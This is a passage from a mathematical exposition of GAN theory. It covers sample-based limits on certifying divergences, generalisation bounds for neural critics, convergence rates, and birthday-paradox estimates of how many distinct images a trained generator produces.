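One possible reason is that the class of critics is too weak. Let $P$ be uniform on the even integers from 1 to 1,000 and $Q$ uniform on the odd ones. The total variation is 1, yet a critic that can only compare its input with a threshold has an error of at least 0.499. The other possible reason is that the class contains a good critic but the optimiser did not find it. A network large enough to compute whether a number is even may still fail to learn this by gradient descent. More test data would not help in either case, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the poor critic's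 error.

A better statistic cannot give a useful general upper bound on total variation from samples either. Suppose a generator has memorised a trillion images drawn from $P$ and outputs them at random. If $P$ is continuous, the total variation between $P$ and the generator's distribution $Q$ is 1. But the probability that 10,000 outputs contain a repeat is about 1 in 20,000, and without a repeat they are indistinguishable from a fresh sample from $P$. An upper bound that is valid for every pair of distributions must therefore nearly always equal 1, even when $Q = P$. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) addresses this kind of obstacle by certifying closeness in a blurred form of total variation instead.

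Under some assumptions about the distributions, a bound on the critic's error can also bound the distance it reports. If $P$ and $Q$ are both Gaussian, the best classifier thresholds a quadratic function of the input, so an engineer can choose a critic class that contains it. For that case, Tao and colleagues prove that the estimate $1-2R(f)$ converges to the true total variation. In one dimension, with means at $\pm\mu$ and unit variance, the expected shortfall is of order $\mu^{-1/3}(\ln n/n)^{2/3}$. It shrinks more slowly when the distributions are closer, which is a drawback for GANs because a successful generator brings them together.

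Another way to get an upper bound is to use a distance that can also be written as a minimum. For the Wasserstein distance, any plan for moving the mass of $P$ onto $Q$ gives an upper bound. In the earlier example on the points 0, 1 and 2, the best plan and the best critic both give 0.6. Husain, Nock and Williamson (2019), in *Adversarial Networks and Autoencoders*, extend this idea to f-GANs with 1-Lipschitz critics. They consider an encoder that maps each real image to noise vectors, from which the generator tries to reconstruct the image. If the generator can produce every possible image, then for any encoder, the average reconstruction error plus a weighted f-divergence between the encoder's noise and the generator's own noise is an upper bound on the f-GAN objective. Computing this bound still requires evaluating the divergence between the two noise distributions, and a critic trained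 to estimate that divergence would again give a lower bound on it.

### The limit on certifying a large KL divergence

Lower bounds have a ceiling of their own when the divergence is unbounded. This matters for critics that estimate KL divergence or mutual information, usually by maximising the left-hand side of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the PAC-Bayesian proof, rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_P f - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q e^{f} \le \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

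McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can reliably certify a KL divergence much above $\ln N$ from $N$ samples without assumptions on the distributions. Let $B$ be any lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ that is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every pair of distributions. Even if $B$ uses full knowledge of $P$, it is at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$ over $N$ samples from $Q$.

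The argument compares $Q$ with a slightly contaminated version of itself, $\tilde Q = (1-\frac1N)Q + \frac1N P$.

1. The density of $\tilde Q$ is everywhere at least $1/N$ times that of $P$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\tilde Q) \le \ln N$, however large $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is.
2. Since $B$ must be valid for $\tilde Q$ too, it exceeds $\ln N$ on samples from $\tilde Q$ with probability at most $\delta$.
3. All $N$ samples from $\tilde Q$ come from its $Q$ part with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least 1/4 for $N \ge 2$. In that case they have the same distribution as samples from $Q$.
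4. So on samples from $Q$, $B$ exceeds $\ln N$ with probability at most $\delta/(1/4) = 4\delta$.

For 10,000 samples the ceiling is 9.2 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take about $10^{43}$ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states this limit for the case where both distributions are known only through samples, as is usual for a critic. For mutual information, McAllester and Stratos prove a separate limit of $2\ln N + 5$, or about 23 nats at $N = 10{,}000$.

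A network can report a larger number. If it scores 50 on every sample from $P$ and 0 on every sample from $Q$, the empirical Donsker–Varadhan value is 50. But the samples could easily miss a region to which $Q$ gives probability $1/N$. If the network scores 50 there as well, $\mathbb{E}_Q e^f$ is at least $e^{50}/N$ and the true value of the expression is at most $\ln N$. MINE, a well-known neural estimator of mutual information, came with a theorem guaranteeing accuracy from far fewer samples. McAllester and Stratos traced this to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality in the proof, which used the range of $f$ instead of the exponentially larger range of $e^f$.

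They also ran the estimators on pairs of correlated 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, with batches of 128 samples. When the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate was 62.0 and MINE's was 34.6. Contrastive predictive coding, which cannot exceed $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$, returned 4.85. The first two estimates exceed $\ln N$, but they carry no guarantee. The experimenters tuned every method against the known answer, and the estimators that gave high values were prone to numerical breakdown.

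Fitting two probability models and subtracting their cross-entropies gave 104.2 nats. The theorem does not apply to this estimate, because each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the models fit. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) suggests that every distribution-free estimator, not just lower bounds, needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information.

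Ordinary discriminators have the same ceiling, but it is harder to see because total variation never exceeds 1 and Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, however far apart the distributions are. Dorent and colleagues derive the best possible lower bound on KL divergence from Jensen–Shannon divergence. Under this bound, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.093 nats implies a KL divergence of at least 0.28 nats. If a discriminator makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh images, its error is at most 0.0003, which certifies a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.690 nats. The certified KL divergence is then at least 7.3 nats, and it would be the same whether the true value was 10 nats or 1,000. For comparison, about half of the images are generated, and $\ln 5{,}000$ is 8.5.

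### A small error can hide a bad gradient

A GAN's generator learns from the slope of the critic's score, but average risk depends only on the score itself. Adding a ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a critic of one variable moves no score by more than 0.001, so the error and the log loss barely change, but the slope changes by up to 10 in either direction.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, study this question for classifier guidance, where the gradient of a classifier's log-probability steers a diffusion model towards a chosen class. In a simulation with 50-dimensional inputs, they multiplied the true class probability by $1 + \frac1n\sin(nx_1)$ over part of the space. As $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the average KL divergence between true and reported label probabilities fell from about $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$,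 but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. When they changed the amplitude of the sine term from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$, the divergence still fell, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

Smoothness assumptions rule out such ripples. Sahu and colleagues show that if the data are bounded, and the first and second derivatives of both the classifier and the true probabilities stay within the same limits, a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ keeps the squared gradient error to order $d\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved, so dividing the divergence by 100 divides the bound on the squared gradient error by only about 10. This result is hard to use as a certificate because, as they note, typical deep networks may violate some of the conditions. The divergence is also the $\Delta$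 of the log-loss identity, which a held-out test cannot measure without knowing the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Overfitting can produce steep gradients without anyone designing them. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) analyses a discriminator that fits every training example confidently even though $P$ and $Q$ overlap. For the loss to be 0.01 at both a real point and a generated point, the discriminator's log-odds must fall from $+4.6$ at the first to $-4.6$ at the second. If the points are 0.001 apart, the average slope is 9,200 in magnitude, and the gaps shrink as the sample grows. This discriminator does badly on new examples, so a held-out test would detect the problem, but the same test would not detect the ripple.

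Verine and colleagues added a term to the training loss that matches the gradient directly, and measured the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, a comparison of image features in which lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the unguided model scored 1.96, guidance from an ordinary discriminator 1.94, and guidance from the gradient-matched one 1.91. The order was the same on two sets of face images, one human and one animal. So ordinary training did not ruin the gradient here. Correcting it brought a small gain and took roughly three to five times the training time per image. Reward models for text mostly avoid this problem, because standard policy-gradient methods use the score of each sampled response and do not differentiate it with respect to the text.

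### High scores away from the data

Even a perfect Wasserstein critic may not rank individual samples by realism. In the example on the points 0, 1 and 2, the optimal critic $f(x)=-x$ scores a generated sample at 0 higher than a real one at 2. At $-5$, where neither distribution has mass, its score is 5, which is higher than at any real point. The critic's objective depends only on its mean scores under $P$ and $Q$, so only the limit on slope constrains its score at $-5$.

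Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, found this problem when they used the critic of ProGAN, a face generator, to steer paths between generated faces. Tiny changes to the noise vector moved the score across much of its range with no significant visible change in the image. One reason is that images have so many inputs. A three-colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million, and changing each by 0.056 can move a 1-Lipschitz score by about 100. When they continued training the critic alone, it began to give higher scores to bright lighting, and the paths drifted towards white faces and then towards extremely overexposed images.

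## Why can the training objective generalise while the generator keeps changing?

The training objective can stay close to its true value throughout a run because its error has an upper bound that does not depend on the generator. A bound for a generator fixed in advance would not cover the generators chosen during training, because training chooses them using the same real images and critics that define the objective. A guarantee for a single critic also stops applying once the generator changes.

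### One inequality for every generator

Let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution of $n$ real images, with probability $1/n$ on each. Training lowers $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q)$, but the engineer wants a small $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$. For any critic $f$ and any generator distribution $Q$,

$$|\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} f - \mathbb{E}_Q f| \le |\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} f - \mathbb{E}_P f| + |\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f|.$$

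Taking the supremum over critics in each term gives an upper bound on $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q)$ in terms of $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$. Exchanging $P$ and $\hat P$ gives the reverse, and together

$$\big|d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q) - d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\big| \le \sup_{f\in\mathcal F} \big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} f - \mathbb{E}_P f\big|.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the real images and the class of critics, not on $Q$, so it stays the same throughout training. If it is 0.05, a generator with a training distance of 0.60 has a true distance between 0.55 and 0.65. A much later generator with a training distance of 0.10 has a true distance between 0.05 and 0.15, no matter how much training used the real images to find it.

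The bound holds even for a generator that has memorised the training set. Such a generator's distribution is $\hat P$, so its training distance is 0 and its true distance equals the right-hand side of the bound. No smaller bound could therefore hold for every generator.

Zhang and colleagues use this to compare the trained generator with the best one available. If training comes within $\eta$ of the smallest possible training distance, the trained generator's true distance exceeds the smallest true distance in the generator class by at most $\eta$ plus twice the right-hand side. The factor of two arises because the argument switches between $P$ and $\hat P$ twice, once for the trained generator and once for the best one. The bound does not depend on the size of the generator class, though they note that an earlier analysis by Dziugaite and co-authors did use it, and that using it may give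 a sharper bound.

The argument requires re-optimising the critic for each generator, because $d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q)$ is a supremum over critics. If the current critic falls 0.2 short of the best one on the training data, the true distance can exceed the reported value by 0.2 plus the sampling error. This shortfall is usually unknown. A frozen critic may fall short by any amount as the generator changes, so its score difference is no longer informative about the distance.

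The same supremum bounds the error in the f-GAN objective, because replacing $P$ with $\hat P$ changes only the term $\mathbb{E}_P T$.

### Bounding the right-hand side

Suppose critics take values in $[0,1]$ and the class contains $1-f$ whenever it contains $f$. The absolute value then makes no difference, and the proof of the bound takes two steps.

1. Replacing one real image changes each critic's mean score by at most $1/n$, so it changes the supremum by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions with this property, shows that the supremum exceeds its expected value by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$.
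2. To bound the expected value, compare the sample with a second, imaginary sample of $n$ images from $P$. Swapping the $i$-th images of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so a random sign in front of the $i$-th difference does too. Splitting the signed sum into its two halves gives $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the right-hand side is therefore at most $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is the usual Rademacher margin with critics' scores in place of losses. For 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is only 0.0055, so the bound depends almost entirely on the Rademacher complexity, which is small for very simple critics. Zhang and colleagues work out the case of a single neuron that outputs $\max(v\cdot(x,1),0)$, with weights $v$ of length 1 and images scaled to length at most 1. The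 trained generator's excess distance is then at most $12.6/\sqrt n$ plus the optimisation error, regardless of the number of pixels. At 50,000 images, the first term is 0.056.

One could also try to estimate the right-hand side by simulation. *Generative bootstrap processes* (Lin and Han, 2026) gives conditions under which samples from a fitted generator reproduce the random fluctuations of $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} f - \mathbb{E}_P f$ across a whole class of functions, and verifies them for a form of Wasserstein GAN. For bounded functions, one requirement is that the variances and covariances of the functions' values on generated samples approach those on real data, which is much of what the engineer was hoping to establish. The result also applies to a fixed class in the limit of many samples, so it offers little for a critic with more weights than there are images.

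### How many images a neural critic needs

Arora and colleagues used this idea to derive a sample size for neural networks. In their definition of generalisation, $Q$ is fixed before the generated sample $\hat Q$ is drawn, and the size of $\hat Q$ must be polynomial so that training can finish in a reasonable time.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns critics with $p$ parameters, restricted to a ball of radius 1. Moving the parameters by a distance $t$ may change a critic's score on any input by at most $Lt$. For the neural net distance, there is a universal constant $c$ such that

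$$n \ge \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

real and generated samples ensure $|d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,\hat Q) - d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)| \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$.

The proof replaces the infinite class of critics with a finite one.

1. Choose a finite set of parameter vectors such that every allowed vector lies within $\varepsilon/(8L)$ of one of them. The logarithm of the number needed is of order $p\log(Lp/\varepsilon)$.
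2. For each critic in the finite set, an inequality of Hoeffding's type makes it very unlikely that the mean score on the real sample is off by more than $\varepsilon/4$. With $n$ as large as the theorem requires, this holds for the whole set at once.
3. Any other critic lies close to one in the set. Switching to that neighbour changes the population mean and the sample mean by at most $\varepsilon/8$ each, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon/2$.
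4. The generated sample contributes another $\varepsilon/2$ by the same argument.

The constant $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the required sample size grows only with its logarithm. The theorem also covers objectives that apply a function to the discriminator's output, if that function is bounded and not too steep. The logarithm in the original GAN objective is unbounded, and practitioners often use $\log(\kappa + (1-\kappa)D)$ with a small $\kappa$ instead. The required sample size grows with the square of the function's largest absolute value. With $\kappa = 0.01$ that value is 4.6, so the theorem requires about 21 times as many samples as it would for a function whose values stay between $-1$ and 1.

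For a critic with $p = 10^7$ parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound requires about $p/\varepsilon^2 = 10^9$ samples, before constants and logarithms. Including the proof's explicit constants, with $L = 1$, raises this to about $5\times10^{10}$. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and the face dataset CelebA about 200,000. With $n = 60{,}000$, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is about 13, but a distance between distributions under critics with values in $[0,1]$ cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. At the same $\varepsilon$, reducing $p/\varepsilon^2$ to 60,000 would take a critic with 600 parameters.

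A parameter count does not reflect how small the weights may be. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound without $p$, based on a complexity bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. It depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector) and on how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this bound may explain why spectral normalisation, which limits those norms, works well in GANs.

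This explanation has little numerical support. Suppose a critic has five layers of width 512, spectral norms of 1, and weight matrices at distance 10 from their references in the norm that the theorem uses. For images of length 1, the complexity bound applies only from about 1.5 million images, where its contribution to the excess distance is 16. Scores lie between $-1$ and 1, so the distance never exceeds 2, and the bound falls below that only at around 2 billion images. With fewer images the bound is vacuous, which leaves open whether the critic overfits.

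### Fresh samples at every iteration

Corollary 3.1 of Arora and colleagues extends the theorem to a whole training run. If training passes through $K$ generators and $\log K \le p$, a sample size of the same order keeps the error below $\varepsilon$ for all of them at once. The condition on $K$ is rarely restrictive, because $\log K$ is only about 14 after a million iterations.

The error on the real images does not depend on the generator, so the engineer can use the same real images throughout. Because the error on the generated images changes with the generator, the corollary relies on a fresh sample from each generator, drawn after that generator is fixed. Each sample has only a tiny chance of being misleading, and the $K$ chances still add up to a small total.

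Without fresh samples, the generator could achieve a small measured distance while its true distance remained large. For example, if an engineer used the same 100 noise vectors throughout training, the generator could learn to turn those vectors into convincing images and every other vector into a grey square. The standard loop avoids this by drawing new noise at each step, which requires only computation. Strictly, though, the corollary requires a full-sized sample from every generator, whereas a GAN usually takes a small batch from each before updating it.

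Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, analyses the effect of using a fixed set of $m$ noise vectors. His bound then contains an extra term that measures how well those vectors represent the noise distribution, across all functions that apply a generator and then a critic. The size of the generator network therefore affects the bound in this case, but the extra term disappears as $m$ grows.

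### Why the full Wasserstein distance does not generalise

The inequality at the start holds for any class of critics, including all 1-Lipschitz functions, but the size of its right-hand side depends on the class. In Lemma 1, Arora and colleagues compare a $d$-dimensional Gaussian $P$, with variance $1/d$ in every coordinate, to its own sample $\hat P$. If the sample size is polynomial in $d$ and $d$ is large enough, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, its maximum, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least 1.1.

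The Jensen–Shannon result does not require high dimension, because a continuous distribution gives any finite sample probability zero. Blurring the samples with a little Gaussian noise does not fix this. Arora and colleagues show that if two independent samples from the Gaussian are each blurred this way, the divergence between them stays within $1/m$ of $\log 2$, where $m$ is the size of each sample. The noise has to be fairly large before the blurred samples overlap.

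The Wasserstein result comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Draws from this Gaussian have length close to 1, and two independent draws are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the probability that a fresh draw falls within 1.2 of a given sample point is below $10^{-32}$. Even with a million sample points, almost all of the Gaussian's mass is more than 1.2 from the nearest one, and any plan that moves this mass onto the sample has to carry it at least that far. The distance from $x$ to the nearest sample point is a 1-Lipschitz critic that detects the difference, because it is 0 on the whole sample and above 1.2 on almost all of the Gaussian's mass. A network with few parameters cannot store all the sample points needed to compute this distance.

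This breaks generalisation in both directions. If the generator is perfect, so that $Q = P$, the true distance is 0, but the measured distance between a real and a generated sample is still at least 1.1. If the generator has memorised the training images, the measured distance is close to 0, but the true distance is above 1.1. The lemma is consistent with the good results of Wasserstein GANs because these GANs train on a neural net distance. The drawback is that a critic too small to store the sample may also fail to detect that a generator produces only a limited set of images.

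### How fast the error can shrink

The Gaussian example is a bad case because the distribution spreads evenly over every dimension. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a generator can approach $P$ as $n$ grows, under assumptions about the smoothness of $P$ and of the critics used to evaluate the generator. A minimax rate is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for every distribution in a given family.

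Write $k$ for the smoothness of the critics, roughly the number of derivatives with bounded size, and $s$ for the smoothness of the density of $P$. The Wasserstein distance corresponds to $k = 1$ and total variation to $k = 0$. For densities on the unit cube in $D$ dimensions, Liang proves that the minimax rate is

$$n^{-(s+k)/(2s+D)} \quad\text{or}\quad n^{-1/2}, \text{ whichever is slower.}$$

The error here is a Sobolev IPM, whose critics have $k$ derivatives bounded in mean square, and $D$ is the number of values in an image. With $D = 3{,}072$, $k = 1$ and no smoothness in the density, halving the error takes $2^{3072}$ times as much data. If the density has ten derivatives, that factor falls to about $2^{281}$. The rate reaches $n^{-1/2}$ for any density once $k$ is at least $D/2$, but critics with 1,536 bounded derivatives are a very weak test of whether two distributions differ.

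In Liang's analysis, a GAN that trains directly on $\hat P$ has a slower guaranteed rate, $n^{-k/D}$, because it does not use the density's smoothness. Training on a smoothed version of the data restores the faster rate, and a practical way to smooth the data is to add Gaussian noise to the images at each step. Liang also reports a later result of his that, for $k$ below $D/2$, estimating the distance alone is no easier than learning the distribution, up to logarithmic factors. These rates therefore also limit the accuracy of a critic's reported value.

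*Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses* (Uppal, Singh and Póczos, 2019) allows the density's smoothness to vary from place to place and measures error with Besov IPMs, a family that includes total variation and Wasserstein-1. The ambient dimension again determines the convergence rate. For some of these distances, classical methods such as kernel density estimates provably converge more slowly than the best possible method, while a suitably built GAN trained on smoothed data matches the best rate up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the minimax problem can be solved, and the networks must grow with the sample.

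Real images probably occupy a small part of pixel space, so later work replaces $D$ with an intrinsic dimension $d$. *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination* (Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan, 2020) assumes that a smooth map $g$ turns $d$ uniform random numbers into a real image, up to small noise and a few outliers. A critic $f$ applied to images is then a function $f(g(u))$ of only $d$ variables. If $f$ and $g$ are Lipschitz, so is $f(g(u))$, and without noise or outliers the Wasserstein error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $d$ above 2. The paper also restricts the generators to smooth maps, which excludes a generator that reproduces only the training images.

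Two other papers obtain rates of $n^{-k/d}$ for Hölder IPMs, whose critics have derivatives bounded at every point. These rates hold up to logarithmic factors and are never faster than $n^{-1/2}$. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) takes $d$ to be the Minkowski dimension, which is based on how many small boxes are needed to cover the data. *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models for Low Intrinsic Data Dimension* (2024) uses definitions of dimension that depend on how probability is spread over the set as well as on the set's shape.

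A smoother density also helps here. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) obtains Liang's formula with $d$ in place of $D$, also for Hölder IPMs. With $d = 20$ and $k = 1$, halving the error takes about a million times as much data if $s = 0$ and 256 times as much if $s = 2$. In *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025), Stéphanovitch points out that earlier Wasserstein GAN theory covered only data on surfaces with the topology of a torus. His estimator handles smooth closed surfaces of any topology and attains the best rate for all $k \ge 1$ at once, so the engineer doesn't have to decide beforehand which of these distances will be used to evaluate the result.

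For neural critics of a fixed architecture, Schreuder and colleagues credit Biau and co-authors with a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, with no dimension in the exponent. The exponent depends on dimension again when the same generator is judged by a stronger distance. Zhang and colleagues convert their single-neuron result into a bound for all bounded Lipschitz critics, and the rate slows from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/(D+3)}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ images of $D = 3{,}072$ values each, $n^{-1/(D+3)}$ is 0.996.

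The generator class also affects the guarantee. Liang bounds the average squared total variation between $P$ and the trained generator by three terms. The first is a sampling error of order $\sqrt{q\log n/n}$, where $q$ measures the critic class's capacity, assuming unlimited generated samples. The second depends on how closely the best generator in the class matches $P$. The third is the worst error, over all generators in the class, with which a critic can approximate the log density ratio between $P$ and that generator. If the critic class is fixed, enlarging the generator class can increase the third term but not reduce it. Enlarging the critic class as well can offset this increase, but it raises the sampling error.

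## What can a small distance under a limited critic hide?

The neural net distance can be small even when a generator produces only a limited set of images. The total variation distance between the real and generated distributions may then be 1, even though no critic in the class gives them noticeably different mean scores.

For example, let $P$ be uniform over all black-and-white images with 1,000 pixels, and suppose each critic depends on a single pixel. A generator that outputs one fixed image half the time and its negative the other half makes every pixel black with probability 1/2, just as $P$ does. The distance is therefore 0, even though the generator produces only 2 of the $2^{1000}$ possible images. With larger critics, the generator needs more images to keep the distance small, but the number needed grows only about as fast as the number of parameters in the critic.

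### How many images are enough

Arora and colleagues prove in their Corollary 3.2 that a generator can be close to $P$ in this distance even if it only memorises a sample. Let $\hat P$ be uniform on $m$ independent draws from $P$. If $m$ is at least the sample size in Theorem 3.1, which is of order $p/\varepsilon^2$ up to a logarithmic factor for critics with $p$ parameters, then $d_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P) \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$. The proof of Theorem 3.1 shows that every critic's mean score on a large enough sample is close to its mean under $P$, which is also why the objective generalises. A generator that outputs the sampled images uniformly at random has exactly those sample means, so no critic in the class can separate it from $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

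The $m$ images need not come from the training set. A generator could output only $m$ other draws from $P$, and an engineer who compared its outputs with the training images would find no copies.

More data does not help the critic, because the corollary bounds the distance between the full distributions $P$ and $\hat P$. With unlimited samples from both, the engineer would know this distance exactly, and it would still be at most $\varepsilon$. Only a richer class of critics, such as one with enough parameters to store all $m$ images, can raise this distance.

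By the corollary, a set of about a billion images is enough to pass the critic with $10^7$ parameters in the earlier example, though a much smaller set may also pass, as in the one-pixel example. Few people would notice from samples that a generator was limited to a billion images. The corollary doesn't show that training leads to such a generator.

The same counting argument explains why a discriminator that does no better than guessing is weak evidence that training succeeded. Arora and colleagues show that if, for any single image, some generator can approximately produce it, then a mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators, up to logarithms, keeps every discriminator in the class within $\varepsilon$ of the value for guessing. A single network with one more layer and on the order of $p^2$ parameters, up to logarithms and a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, can imitate the mixture.

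### Counting duplicates

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether trained GANs have this problem. Their method uses the birthday paradox, in which a group of just 23 people has a better-than-even chance of including two who share a birthday. They drew a batch of $s$ generated images, used an automatic similarity measure to find the 20 closest pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If such batches contained duplicates about half the time, they estimated that the generator produced about $s^2$ distinct images.

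On CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of faces, batches of about 400 were enough for a 50% chance of a duplicate from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and from a mixture of three DCGANs. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of 160,000 distinct images. If $N$ images are equally likely, a batch of $s$ contains a repeat with probability about $1-e^{-s^2/(2N)}$, so a 50% chance gives a somewhat lower estimate of $N \approx 0.72s^2$, or 115,000. Arora and Zhang also found duplicates in 90% of batches of 640, which gives 89,000 by the same formula. ALI, a GAN whose discriminator judges images paired with their noise vectors, needed batches of 1,000 for a 50% chance of a duplicate, and squaring that gives an estimate of one million.

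On CIFAR-10, they tested a Stacked GAN separately for each class, measuring similarity with the features of an image classifier. Batch sizes ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, so the estimates run from 2,500 to 250,000 images per class, compared with 6,000 per class in the dataset. On both datasets, the training images closest to the duplicates looked different from them, so the generators had lost diversity without simply copying their training data.

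These estimates depend on how evenly the generator spreads its probability. If one image has probability 10%, a batch of 20 contains it at least twice with probability 0.61, no matter how varied the other images are. Arora and Zhang argue that such unevenness would itself be a failure. A better similarity measure could only find more duplicates, so in that respect their estimates are too high. The test also needs sharp images, and it didn't work on variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, because the faces they generated were too blurry to compare.

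The evidence linking diversity to the critic's size is weaker. When Arora and Zhang widened DCGAN's discriminator and changed nothing else, estimated diversity grew almost linearly with the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits Corollary 3.2, but they call it a crude first test. ALI's higher diversity is not guaranteed either. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) describes a theorem from a later version of the work, showing that the objective for this kind of GAN can also be near its optimum when the generator produces few distinct images.

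Later studies used recognition networks instead of human inspection to estimate how many distinct faces a generator can produce. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports about 60,000 distinct faces from a generator trained on 20,000 images. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) estimates an upper bound on how many different people a generator can depict, by calculating how many fit into a recognition network's feature space before two become too similar. For StyleGAN3, the bound is 1.43 million when the network mistakes one person for another 0.1% of the time, but only 17,960 at an error rate of 1% and 562 at 10%.

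For DCFace, which generates many images of each synthetic person, the bound at 0.1% is 11,900. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that DCFace has supplied 20,000 synthetic identities, so by this estimate some would be too similar to tell apart at that threshold. The 2018 and 2023 studies count people, while Arora and Zhang counted images, so comparing the totals doesn't show whether diversity has improved since 2017.

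### A distance can be positive and still very weak

One way to try to rule out hidden differences is to choose critics whose distance is zero only when $P = Q$. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weak condition is enough: the linear span of the class, meaning all weighted sums of its critics plus a constant, can approximate every bounded continuous function uniformly. If every critic has the same mean under $P$ and $Q$, then so does every weighted sum, and therefore so does every bounded continuous function, which implies that $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The condition is also necessary when the inputs form a closed and bounded set.

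Single-neuron critics $\max(v\cdot(x,1),0)$, with a weight vector $v$ of length 1, satisfy the condition on such a set because their weighted sums are networks with one hidden layer of any width, which can approximate any continuous function there. One-pixel critics fail the condition because a sum of functions of single pixels cannot depend on how two pixels vary together.

However, a distance that is never zero for different distributions can still be tiny. Zhang and colleagues compare the neural distance with a stronger one, the bounded Lipschitz distance, whose critics are 1-Lipschitz with values in $[-1,1]$. They point out that the ratio of the stronger distance to the neural distance can be unbounded. For example, let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Q$ uniform on the $N$ points $\frac{1}{2N}, \frac{3}{2N}, \dots, \frac{2N-1}{2N}$. The bounded Lipschitz distance is $1/(4N)$, but the single-neuron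 distance is only about $1/(8N^2)$, so the ratio is about $2N$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases.

The weights in the sum determine how much is lost. If $g = w_0 + \sum_i w_i f_i$ for critics $f_i$ in the class, then

$$|\mathbb{E}_P g - \mathbb{E}_Q g| \le \Big(\sum_i |w_i|\Big)\, d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q).$$

Building a triangular spike of height 1 that falls to zero at 0.01 on either side of the origin takes three single neurons with weights of about 100, $-200$ and 100, whose absolute values total 400. A neural distance of 0.001 therefore guarantees only that the spike's mean differs by at most 0.4 between $P$ and $Q$. Wider critics help because they can represent such functions with smaller total weight.

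The guarantee becomes very weak in high dimensions. For critics that are single neurons and inputs of norm at most 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most of order $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)^{2/(D+3)}$, up to logarithms. For CIFAR-10 images, where $D = 3{,}072$, the neural distance would have to be about $10^{-463}$ to guarantee a bounded Lipschitz distance of at most 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

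With a richer class of critics, a small distance rules out more differences between the distributions, but sampling error increases. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the trained generator's excess distance contains the term $4\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, so enlarging the class loosens the bound. They call this the discrimination-generalisation trade-off in their title.

A small neural distance can control KL divergence under a stronger condition. If $P$ and $Q$ have positive densities and the critics' span contains $\log(p/q)$, then applying the inequality above to $g = \log(p/q)$ gives

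$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le \Lambda\, d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q),$$

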